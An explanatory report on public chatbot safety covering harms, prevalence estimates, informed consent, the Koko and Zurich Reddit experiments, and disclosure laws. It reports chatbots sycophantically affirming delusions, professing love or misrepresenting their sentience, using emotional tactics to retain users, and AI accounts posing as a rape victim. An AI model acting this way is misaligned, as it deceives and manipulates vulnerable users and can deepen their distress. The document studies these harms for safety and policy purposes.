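# Safety practices for public chatbots: informed consent, guardrails and demographic monitoring

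## How a public chatbot works and how it can harm its users

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Nearly all widely used chatbots today run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Some are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user over many conversations, and mental-health chatbots offer support or something close to therapy. These categories overlap in practice, because many people discuss their personal problems with general assistants.

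Three safety practices have developed for public chatbots. Informed consent is permission given freely by a person who is able to decide and who understands what using the chatbot involves, including its risks. Guardrails are measures that limit what a chatbot says or does, through the model's training or the system around it. Demographic monitoring means repeatedly measuring whether a chatbot's quality, refusals or harms differ between groups of users. All three depend on who controls each part of the chatbot, which is easiest to see by following one message.

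### From the user's message to the stored log

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website and a customer types, "My head hurts, what can I take?" The chain is the operator, the company or body that makes the chatbot available to the public. It probably rents the underlying model from a model developer, the company that trained it. OpenAI is both the operator and the model developer of ChatGPT.

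Before sending a customer's message to the model, the operator's software puts standing instructions in front of it, such as "be friendly", "recommend our own brand" or "send prescription questions to the pharmacist". The customer usually never sees these instructions. The software also adds the conversation so far, because the model by itself retains nothing between replies. Some products also add notes from earlier conversations.

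The operator's instructions may conflict with the user's, so the model developer decides in advance which should take priority. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published rulebook for its models, ranks OpenAI first, then the operator, then the user. It calls the operator the "developer", meaning whoever builds a product on the model. Operators and users can override many of the defaults, but some limits apply to both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who wants help making a bomb, and OpenAI (2025) names self-harm instructions as another request where simply obeying could do harm.

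Training also gives a model tendencies that no written rule mentions. Human raters score sample replies, and the developer tunes the model towards the replies that score well. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) points out that people enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, so a model can learn from these scores to agree with its users whether or not they are right. This tendency is usually called sycophancy. The model the pharmacy chain rents comes with it, and the chain's own instructions may do little to reduce it.

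As one of several layers of protection, the operator can run a safety classifier before or after the chatbot's model writes its reply. The classifier is a second model that scores a message or reply for a kind of risk, such as self-harm, and triggers an action if the score is above a set threshold. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the software replaces an offensive reply with a canned one. In 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The company considers that model more consistent in applying safety guidelines, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

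The reply then appears on the customer's screen, and the system saves the exchange in a log. The operator largely decides how long to keep this record and who may read it, within the law and its contract with the model developer. The developer may also hold a copy. The customer controls only what the product's settings offer.

### The main harms

Dinan and colleagues drew up an early list of dangers when most chatbots of this kind did little more than make small talk. A chatbot might produce offensive content, agree with a user's offensive remarks, or give unsafe advice when someone's safety was at stake. They treated leaks of personal information and worse performance for some demographic groups as outside their main scope. A list drawn up today should include both, along with harms that develop over weeks of conversation.

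The plainest harm is wrong advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues report that two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Both were acting out a scenario for an experiment, so nobody was harmed.

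A chatbot can also worsen distress or feed a delusion. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes one such case involving a ChatGPT user, and links such delusions to replies that affirm or encourage grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which sometimes answered elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The most serious cases involve suicide, and families have sued, some over the deaths of minors.

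Users can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot without holding any false belief. For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities concerned with harm from AI. One isolated user described an "addiction to ai for about a year". A possible turning point came only when the bot produced something so upsetting that the user felt guilt and shame.

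A chatbot can also manipulate its users, even if its operator never intended it to. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. Every participant had encountered a chatbot that professed romantic love or strong friendship, and one that misrepresented its sentience or abilities. The paper also cites research on companion apps that use emotional tactics to keep users from ending a conversation.

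Users' private data can be exposed without a hacker. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team assigned to search through millions of ChatGPT messages. Sarah, who used to do this kind of work, felt as if she was reading people's diaries for a living. The review was meant to protect people, but the team could not keep up, and users who thought their chats were private still lost some privacy.

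Chatbots can serve some groups of users worse than others. Alana, an early chatbot, said that Santa Claus was "definitely dead" while reading out a newspaper story, which Dinan and colleagues list as an example of content unsuitable for children. More seriously, Dohnány and colleagues argue that models work best on language like that in their training data, and so may do worse with the unusual ways of communicating that mark some psychiatric conditions.

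### How common these conversations are

Most discussion of scale still starts with the figures in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company published them on 27 October as initial estimates.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
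| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at the time at more than 800 million people a week. With an audience of that size, the first row represents about 1.2 million people and the second about 560,000, with some people counted in more than one row. The audience has since passed 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*. That would raise the first figure to 1.35 million if the share is still 0.15%, which is unclear. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots with suicidal thoughts and other mental-health problems, still cited 0.15% in November 2026.

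Newer figures on related questions vary widely because researchers counted different things. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% involved a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, while 4.90% mentioned mental health at all. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 of the 1.5 million Claude conversations they examined from one week of December 2025.

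Surveys count people who have ever used a chatbot for a given purpose, so their figures are far higher. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* found that 19.2% of respondents, aged 12 to 21, had at some point asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, and most of those had told nobody. Teenagers use ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day, according to OpenAI's figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), but this average obscures the under 2% who use it for more than three hours at a stretch.

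All counts from chat logs rely on automatic detection, which can flag a conversation it should not, such as a novelist working on a death scene (a false positive), or miss one it should have flagged (a false negative). McBain and colleagues checked their classifier against human judgement on 370 conversations. It caught 87% of those about mental health and correctly passed over 95% of the rest. Only 67% of the conversations it flagged were about mental health, because most conversations were about other topics and even a small error rate among them produced many false positives.

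The rarer a condition is, the larger the share of a detector's flags that are wrong. Suppose 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are at risk of suicide, and a detector catches 87% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It finds about 1,305 of those at risk and misses 195. It also flags nearly 50,000 people who are not at risk, so only about one flag in 40 is right. An operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false positives, and it warns that small changes in measurement can shift its estimates considerably. False negatives are harder to count. Dohnány and colleagues expect filters to catch open talk of suicide but to be much less sensitive to a belief that grows a little with each exchange.

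### Why the shares do not show what caused the distress

Even a perfect count would not show what caused the distress. OpenAI notes that distress exists in every society, and a service with hundreds of millions of users would carry conversations about suicide even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health. Measuring harm from the 0.15% would require knowing how many of the same people would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and the estimate does not include that comparison. Loneliness and isolation, which often accompany mental illness, also push people towards longer chatbot use, so illness and heavy use would occur together even if the illness always came first.

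NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her story gives good reason to worry that a chatbot can take the place of people who might have stepped in, though a single case cannot show whether she would otherwise have told one of them.

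A low share does not show that the chatbot is harmless either, and there are reasons to think that some of the harm is real. Dohnány and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which the user voices a suspicion, the chatbot affirms it, and the user's strengthened suspicion becomes part of the conversation the model responds to. In 300 simulated conversations between two copies of a small OpenAI model, one playing the user and the other the chatbot, paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. This is some evidence about how models adapt, but weak evidence about human minds. Sharma and colleagues looked in real conversations for signs that a distorted belief had taken hold, such as a user acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably an underestimate, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

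Of the 185 first-hand and second-hand accounts of harm in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 102 involved delusions and 29 involved loss of sleep. People who had a bad experience are the ones who send in such accounts, so the collection can't show how common these harms are among users in general.

### Three levels of evidence

Claims that a chatbot is safe or that a guardrail works rest on three very different kinds of evidence. Test evidence comes from writing difficult messages, sending them to the chatbot and grading its replies. Live evidence comes from real users' conversations with the chatbot. Outcome evidence concerns what happened to users, such as whether they made a better decision, sought help or recovered.

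After OpenAI's October 2025 update, the score for avoiding disallowed replies rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on a new test of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company built the test around cases its models had handled badly, so the low starting score is weak evidence of how they performed in ordinary use. It also estimated that, in live traffic, replies falling short of its standards in challenging mental-health conversations had dropped by 65%. Both results depend on grading the text of replies, and clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. Neither result measures how the people who received the new replies fared.

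Bean and colleagues found that language models identified medical conditions far more often on their own than people did with their help. They gave ten medical scenarios to three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They also recruited 1,298 members of the British public and randomly assigned them to use either one of the models or whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search and their own knowledge. People using a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The two groups were about equally accurate in deciding whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance, and most people in both chose wrongly.

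Information was lost in the conversations between users and models. In 16 of the 30 exchanges that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the chats, but users often failed to pick it out from among the wrong suggestions. The participants were not really ill, so the study measured their decisions rather than their health. The models are also now old, and a newer one may ask better questions. Testing this would require trials with people, because when Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated users, the models scored better and the results only weakly predicted how real people had done.

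## What informed consent requires of a chatbot

The volunteers in Bean and colleagues' experiment knew they were taking part in research. Most people who use a chatbot at home have agreed only to its terms of service, usually with a click. Whether that click is informed consent depends on what consent is, and the fullest accounts of it come from medicine and research on people.

### The elements of consent

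The Belmont Report, which a US national commission wrote in 1979, is one of the best-known short accounts of informed consent. It divides consent to research into information, comprehension and voluntariness (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Read the Belmont Report*). The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp give a longer list, on which most writers agree, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of a 1986 book: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself.

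When a man signs up for a chatbot that offers help with anxiety, disclosure means that the operator tells him what the chatbot does, what could go wrong and what else he could try. Understanding means that he takes this in. The Belmont commission made researchers responsible for checking that their volunteers had understood, if necessary with a test, and held that this duty grows with the risk. His choice is voluntary if nobody threatens him or wins him over with an improper inducement, and an offer that is harmless to most people can be improper if he is desperate. Capacity, or competence, means that he is able to make the decision, which a young child or a severely ill person may not be. Finally, authorisation means that he gives the operator permission to go ahead.

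Faden and Beauchamp put most weight on authorisation. A patient can submit to a doctor's orders without giving permission for anything, much as a child submits to a headteacher's punishment. Someone who authorises a treatment uses their own authority to let another person act, and takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. Disclosure matters less in their account than in most laws. A doctor who needs an operation may already understand it, and can then give informed consent without having it explained.

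Much of the confusion about chatbots comes from a second meaning of "informed consent". In hospitals and courts, the term often means only that someone followed the required procedure, such as getting a signature. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, aged 19, who after long thought agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is 21. She has truly authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal force. Chatbot users are often in the opposite position, because their click may satisfy the rules even though they have little idea what they have allowed.

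### What a click on "I agree" records

Terms of service are a contract covering matters such as who may use the product and who is liable if something goes wrong. They may bind people who never read them. A notice, such as a label saying "this is an AI", only gives information. An operator can display one without the user agreeing to anything or even looking at it.

Consent in data protection law is permission to use someone's personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to prove that it has this permission. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues point out in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) that the regulation focuses mainly on proof that the person agreed, and does not require proof that they understood particular terms. A user could validly consent to a companion app storing their chats and still know nothing about the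 risk of becoming dependent on it.

People seldom read the terms they accept online. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) had 543 people sign up to NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read at an average speed, and its terms of service about 15 minutes. Nearly three-quarters of the participants skipped the privacy policy with a "quick join" option, and the others spent an average of 73 seconds on it. All participants were shown the terms of service. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% accepted. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. About 98% of participants missed these clauses.

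There is little reason to expect chatbot users to read the terms more closely. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) describes their language as prohibitively difficult for users and says people probably do not read the updates either.

Better presentation helps less than one might hope. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned 293 parents to one of six presentations of the privacy policy for a children's learning app, then asked them six questions about it. Parents needed at least five correct answers to pass. With plain text, the median parent spent ten seconds on the policy, and only 17.4% passed. In the exit survey, 81.5% of that group felt that they understood the terms, although by then they had seen the correct answers. Of the parents shown a design that added a timed recap in illustrated slides, 41.7% passed, but the difference from plain text was not statistically significant after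 correction for multiple comparisons.

Three of the designs let parents consent regardless of their quiz scores, and 97.3% of those who failed consented, as did 96.9% of those who passed. Clicking "agree" therefore did not indicate whether a parent had understood.

In the other three designs, parents who failed had to review the material and try again, and could not consent if they failed twice. Of the 113 who retook the quiz, 75 improved their score but only 29 passed. Even with the slides, 22 of 48 parents never passed. An operator that applied such a test strictly would turn away a large share of its users, which is a serious drawback if the product helps people. The parents were in a paid study about an imagined request from their child, so people with more at stake might try harder, or might be in more of a hurry.

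Results from medicine are more encouraging. Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, reviewed 27 studies of digital consent to medical procedures and concluded that digital tools can improve patients' understanding. However, many of these tools, such as videos, support a conversation with a clinician, and chatbot users have no such conversation. The reviewers also concluded that AI tools are not yet suitable for informing patients without medical oversight, which is a reason not to rely on a chatbot alone to explain its own risks.

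### Does ordinary use need informed consent?

The case for asking every user for informed consent rests on four premises: chatbot use carries material risks, users cannot see them, operators know more about them than users do, and anyone who exposes people to serious hidden risks must first get their informed consent. The fourth premise often goes unstated. The obvious reply to it is that people buy ladders and paracetamol without signing a consent form. We expect the makers of consumer products to make them reasonably safe and to warn about the remaining dangers.

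A risk is material if a reasonable person would want to know about it before deciding. Delusions and emotional dependence are material risks for someone who turns to a companion chatbot every night for comfort, but remote ones for someone who wants a recipe. A material risk can't be enough on its own to require consent, since ladders and paracetamol can kill and people buy them without a formal consent process. But materiality does support stronger protection where the risk is higher.

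The ladder comparison is a weaker answer to the claim that users cannot see the risks. A person on a ladder can see how far they could fall, but a person whose suspicions a chatbot has been confirming for weeks may feel only that somebody finally understands. The operator's instructions, which users usually can't see, may also give the chatbot its own goal for the conversation. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for a month. Day had a goal for each conversation, which the researchers revealed only afterwards. The explanation left some participants feeling more in control and others disenchanted.

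A defender of the consumer model can answer that paracetamol's danger to the liver is also invisible, and that a leaflet deals with it. A warning may work in much the same way for a chatbot's wrong answers about medicine. It works less well against a harm that gradually changes users' judgement, because they need that judgement to act on the warning.

Operators know more than their users because they can study millions of conversations and compare versions of a model, while each user sees only their own chats. What operators know is still limited. OpenAI's counts of distressed users, for example, do not show what caused the distress. But an operator that knows about a danger has at least as much reason to remove it as to ask users to consent to it. If an operator knows that its model affirms delusions, fixing the model helps users far more than telling them about the fault.

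The unstated fourth premise is the weakest. Consent has a special place in medicine because a doctor does something to a particular patient, who has to trust the doctor's skill. *A Medical Ethics Framework for Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs and McHardy, 2023) argues that medical ethics also suits medical chatbots, because users experience the conversation as individual care even if the institution behind it sees its role as informing the public. The framework is meant for chatbots in a position comparable to a doctor's, which excludes most uses of a general assistant.

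Asking for consent can also leave users worse off. Faden and Beauchamp hold that a person who authorises an act shares responsibility for the consequences, or bears all of it, as long as the other party acts carefully. An operator could try to use a consent screen as a defence, arguing that the user knew the chatbot might encourage a delusion and went ahead. If users understand as little as the parents in Ma and colleagues' experiment did, they would be taking on responsibility for risks they did not understand.

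These objections leave room for a narrower rule. Operators owe every user a reasonably safe product and plain warnings about the remaining risks. They should also seek informed consent when they offer something close to treatment, build a product around an emotional relationship, or experiment on users in ways that could hurt them. Even then, consent should not excuse a danger that the operator could reasonably have removed.

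### Cases in which consent fails

Koko is an online service where people ask for emotional support and other users reply. In October 2022, it let repliers draft their messages with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and then edit, send or reject the drafts. The trial produced about 30,000 messages for some 4,000 people, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Recipients rated these messages more highly than ones people had written alone, and response times halved. Koko stopped after a few days because the exchanges "felt kind of sterile". The high ratings are evidence about the messages, but they don't show whether the recipients were any better a week later.

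Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, then wrote on Twitter that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work". Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris replied that by "people" he had meant himself and his team, that Koko had explained the AI's role when users joined, and that each message carried a note saying it was written with "Koko Bot". Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* nevertheless describes users as disliking the replies once they knew about the AI's role.

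If Morris's account is right, Koko disclosed the AI but did not get users' authorisation for the trial. Users had asked other people for support, and a note about how a message was written is not a request to join a test of an unproven method. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports that Morris also thought consent unnecessary because users had signed the standard user agreement, but signing that agreement does not amount to consenting to an experiment. In the same article, the ethicist Art Caplan calls for clear consent from people with mental-health problems, preferably with an independent review, and for a warning that the technology is experimental. No ethics board reviewed the trial, and the rules did not require a review.

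From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the software generated 16 possible replies to each post, a model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after an average delay of about 15 minutes. In one version of the experiment, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

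The team commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478, leaving out those that later disappeared from the forum. Personalised replies earned a mark for changing someone's view 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies without personal information, 9% for those from a model trained on the forum's successful comments, and about 3% for human comments.

Members of a Reddit forum did not know they were in an experiment. Some AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers told the moderators afterwards that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm.

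Disclosure failed here, and so did authorisation, because people cannot permit an experiment they have never heard of. The Belmont Report lets researchers withhold some information if this is truly necessary, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to tell participants afterwards where appropriate. The Zurich team intended to tell the forum, and the university called the risks minimal. But the report's usual example is a volunteer who knows they are in a study and that some of its features will stay secret until the end. That example is hard to extend to people who do not know there is a study, especially if an AI account posing as a rape victim may be arguing with a real one.

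A later experiment also weakens the claim that the secrecy was necessary. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) obtained consent at the start and told participants that they might meet persuasive material, but could still study covert persuasion. It also used a system that alerted the researchers at once to unsafe exchanges. Asking first does have a scientific drawback, because people who know they are in a study may behave differently. The Zurich team gave this as one of its reasons for working on a live forum.

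The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" in advance and advised the team to inform participants "as much as possible", according to Swissinfo. The university told 404 Media that this advice was not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers decided not to publish their results, and the principal investigator received a formal warning, according to the moderators. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee now intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand.

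Technology companies experiment on their own users far more often than universities do. An operator might give half its users a warmer version of a chatbot and measure which half talks longer. The users have agreed to this only through the terms of service, if at all, so they have not properly authorised the experiment, and usually the operator has not properly disclosed it either. Swissinfo compares the Zurich study to an experiment in which Facebook tested the emotional impact of its news feed. Facebook defended the research as important but later admitted that it had conducted it in the wrong way.

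The company has a serious argument that requiring consent only for the comparison would penalise the more careful course. It could instead release the warmer version to everyone at once without asking, but would then learn less about whether the change did harm. The Belmont commission recommended independent review for any activity with an element of research. A reviewer can treat a test of button colours differently from a test of a new personality on lonely people, which should also require an explicit invitation to take part. Private companies are mostly free to ignore this advice.

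Updates raise a related problem even when nobody is running an experiment. Suppose a woman has talked to the same companion chatbot every evening for a year, and an update makes it distant. She gave permission for a relationship with the old character. Faden and Beauchamp allow that people can authorise something broadly or narrowly, and a clause that lets the operator change the product at any time is about as broad as permission can be. The clause may well be legally sufficient, but it hardly shows that she agreed to this change, so authorisation fails again. Her choice to stay is not fully voluntary either, because she can reject the new character only by giving up the companion. The operator should have told her at the start that the character might change. It could also have warned her before the update and let her keep the old version for a while.

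A user in psychosis can lack the capacity to consent. He may read every word of a warning and take it as further proof of a plot against him. A diagnosis alone does not show that someone lacks capacity, since some people with a psychotic illness can make their own decisions much of the time. The Belmont Report calls for periodic reassessment of a person's ability to decide. It also says researchers should let people choose as far as they are able, and involve someone who will act in their interest.

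A chatbot's operator can do very little of this. It never meets the user, who may have clicked through the consent screen months before falling ill. Automatic detection during conversations can help, but it produces many false alarms because the condition is rare. These users depend much more on guardrails than on their consent.

### Therapeutic misconception and the first session

Some people are capable of deciding and read everything they are shown, but still misunderstand what a chatbot can do for them. Patients in clinical trials make a similar mistake when they assume that their treatment is the one a doctor considers best for them, although the purpose of the trial is to produce knowledge. Ethicists call this common mistake therapeutic misconception. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023) applies the term to people who overestimate the therapeutic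 help a mental-health chatbot can give and underestimate its limits.

Their imaginary example is Jane, who has lost her job and can no longer easily afford her weekly trips to a distant therapist. The therapist suggests a $10-a-month chatbot to track Jane's moods between less frequent sessions. Jane improves, and tells the chatbot things she has never told the therapist. A couple of months later, she becomes depressed again and mentions suicidal thoughts. The chatbot offers exercises, reading and helpline numbers, and alerts the therapist, as its makers intended. Jane is disappointed because she had come to expect proper therapy from it. Her therapist had explained its role correctly at the start, but one explanation was not enough to prevent this misunderstanding.

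Marketing can make the mistake more likely. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon found that the website of Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, said the product should not replace clinical care but also presented it as an answer to waiting lists and gaps in traditional care. They also cite a study in which users felt Woebot was "a real person that showed concern", even though it had reminded them that it was not.

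Before the first session, an operator should explain at least the points below. Most come from Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, and the mention of alternatives comes from the Belmont Report. The wording is an example, and an operator would have to adapt it to describe its own product accurately.

| What to explain | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| What the chatbot is | This is a computer program. It is not a therapist, and no therapist is reading your messages. |
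| What it is for | It can help you practise ways of coping with worry and low mood. It cannot diagnose you or replace treatment. |
| What could go wrong | It may misunderstand you, agree with you when it shouldn't, or give bad advice. It may work less well for some groups of people. |
| What happens in a crisis | It cannot keep you safe in an emergency. Call this number to speak to a person. |
| Who can see the chats | A therapist's duty of confidentiality does not cover this conversation. Here is who can read it, how we use it and how to delete it. |
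| Other choices | You could see a doctor or call a helpline instead. You can stop using this at any time. |

The operator should then ask two or three questions, such as what the user would do in an emergency, and explain again after a wrong answer. Judging by the parents in Ma and colleagues' experiment, some people will still answer incorrectly. Locking them out could leave them with no help, so offering them a conversation with a person would be better. Jane's case suggests repeating the main points later, particularly if someone starts to use the chatbot in place of treatment. However, the experiments on consent measured what people understood, and a user who answers every question correctly could still come to harm.

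### State laws on mental-health chatbots

Several US states have decided that telling users about the risks is not enough. According to The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026), Utah, Nevada and Illinois acted first, in 2025, and took different approaches.

Utah permits mental-health chatbots but regulates them. Its House Bill 452, as passed in 2025, requires operators to tell users they are dealing with an AI before they can use the chatbot, and restricts the sale and sharing of what users type. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 prohibits companies from offering an AI system designed to provide mental-health care that requires a licence, or from claiming that their system can provide it.

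Illinois law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for supporting work such as administration, but may not let it conduct therapy with a client. They need the client's written consent to use AI with a recorded or transcribed session. Agreeing to broad terms of use does not count as consent, so the law's definition is unusually close to Faden and Beauchamp's idea of authorisation.

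In 2026, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont joined Illinois and Nevada in banning AI therapy chatbots, bringing the total to seven by November, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). An October survey published by an app company, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), counts six states with laws aimed at such chatbots. It includes Utah, which is not on Ruder's list, but leaves out Colorado and Maine, so the total depends on which laws are counted.

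"Ban" is also an imprecise word for the Illinois and Nevada laws, which restrict what companies and professionals may offer but do not stop anyone from telling a general assistant about their depression. A ban protects people who would misjudge a therapy chatbot's limits, without relying on a consent screen to correct them. It also takes away an option from people who understand those limits and, like Jane, have trouble paying for or reaching a therapist.

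A separate group of laws covers companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states that have passed them. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. These laws commonly address chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

In the summer of 2026, California was considering a further step, Senate Bill 903, which would require a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice, according to So (2026) in *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening, and that anyone can reach in a few clicks.

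## Telling users that they are talking to an AI

An operator that offers a chatbot character called "Psychologist" should at least notify people that it is a computer program. This notice is called an AI disclosure. It can be a label above the chat window, a spoken sentence at the start of a call, or a reminder during a long conversation.

A notice that they are talking to an AI gives users one of the facts they need for informed consent. It leaves out how the chatbot might affect them, what the operator wants from the conversation and where else they could go for help. Nobody checks that users have understood the notice or are able to make the decision, and nobody asks for their permission, so they can know that they are talking to a machine and still have authorised almost nothing. The notice does make the choice a little freer, because someone who would rather talk to a person can leave.

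### What the rules require

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required AI disclosure since 2 August 2026. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers must give this information clearly, no later than the first interaction. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The provider is often also the operator, but a pharmacy chain that puts another company's finished chatbot on its website may not count as the provider.

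Providers do not have to give notice if the use of AI would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It can cover a coding assistant sold only to professional developers, or a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A chatbot open to the general public does not qualify, because the public includes children and people with cognitive disabilities, who may find the use of AI less obvious.

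Under the guidelines, a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating that "this system uses LLMs". One prominent notice before the first interaction will probably be enough in most cases. For AI companions, and for chatbots that talk to children or people in distress, the Commission thinks periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary". It also expects a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about it. But the Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a label that is always there.

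California's default is the reverse. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the operator of a companion chatbot has to give notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a law firm's briefing, points out that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway, since users can sue. A user injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000 for each one. The law does not cover bots used only for customer service, so it would not apply to the pharmacy chain's chatbot.

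The bill as passed has stricter rules for users the operator knows are minors. The operator must always tell them that they are talking to an AI. It must also remind them, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have required operators to notify every user at the start and then every three hours.

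California has since replaced its rules for minors. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the text of a law, signed in September, that removes the three-hour interval. From 1 July 2027, the law requires operators to give children a notice and reinforce it "periodically". California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the three-hour interval probably still applies in December 2026. If SB 1119 takes effect on the usual date, neither the old rule nor the new one will be in force for the first half of 2027.

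New York requires reminders for adults too. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), an interview with the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo, describes a state law that requires companion platforms to tell users at least once every three hours that their companion is not a person and "is unable to feel human emotion". The statement about emotion goes further than California's notice. It addresses the belief that a companion loves its user, which many people may hold even when they know that the companion is a program.

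Singapore has chosen a voluntary approach with much more information. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, asks operators to publish a "chatbot info card", which it compares to a medical label. The card should answer four questions that came out of interviews with local users:

- What can the chatbot be used for, and what can it not do?
- How reliable and safe is it?
- What happens to users' data?
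- How can users report a problem?

Each answer needs at least one specific statement that a user can act on, and "we take safety seriously" is not enough. Before the first conversation, the operator should show a short safety statement with a link to the card, which should remain easy to find afterwards. Operators should write the card at about secondary-school reading level and update it when the chatbot changes in ways that matter to users, for example when a new underlying model answers sensitive questions differently.

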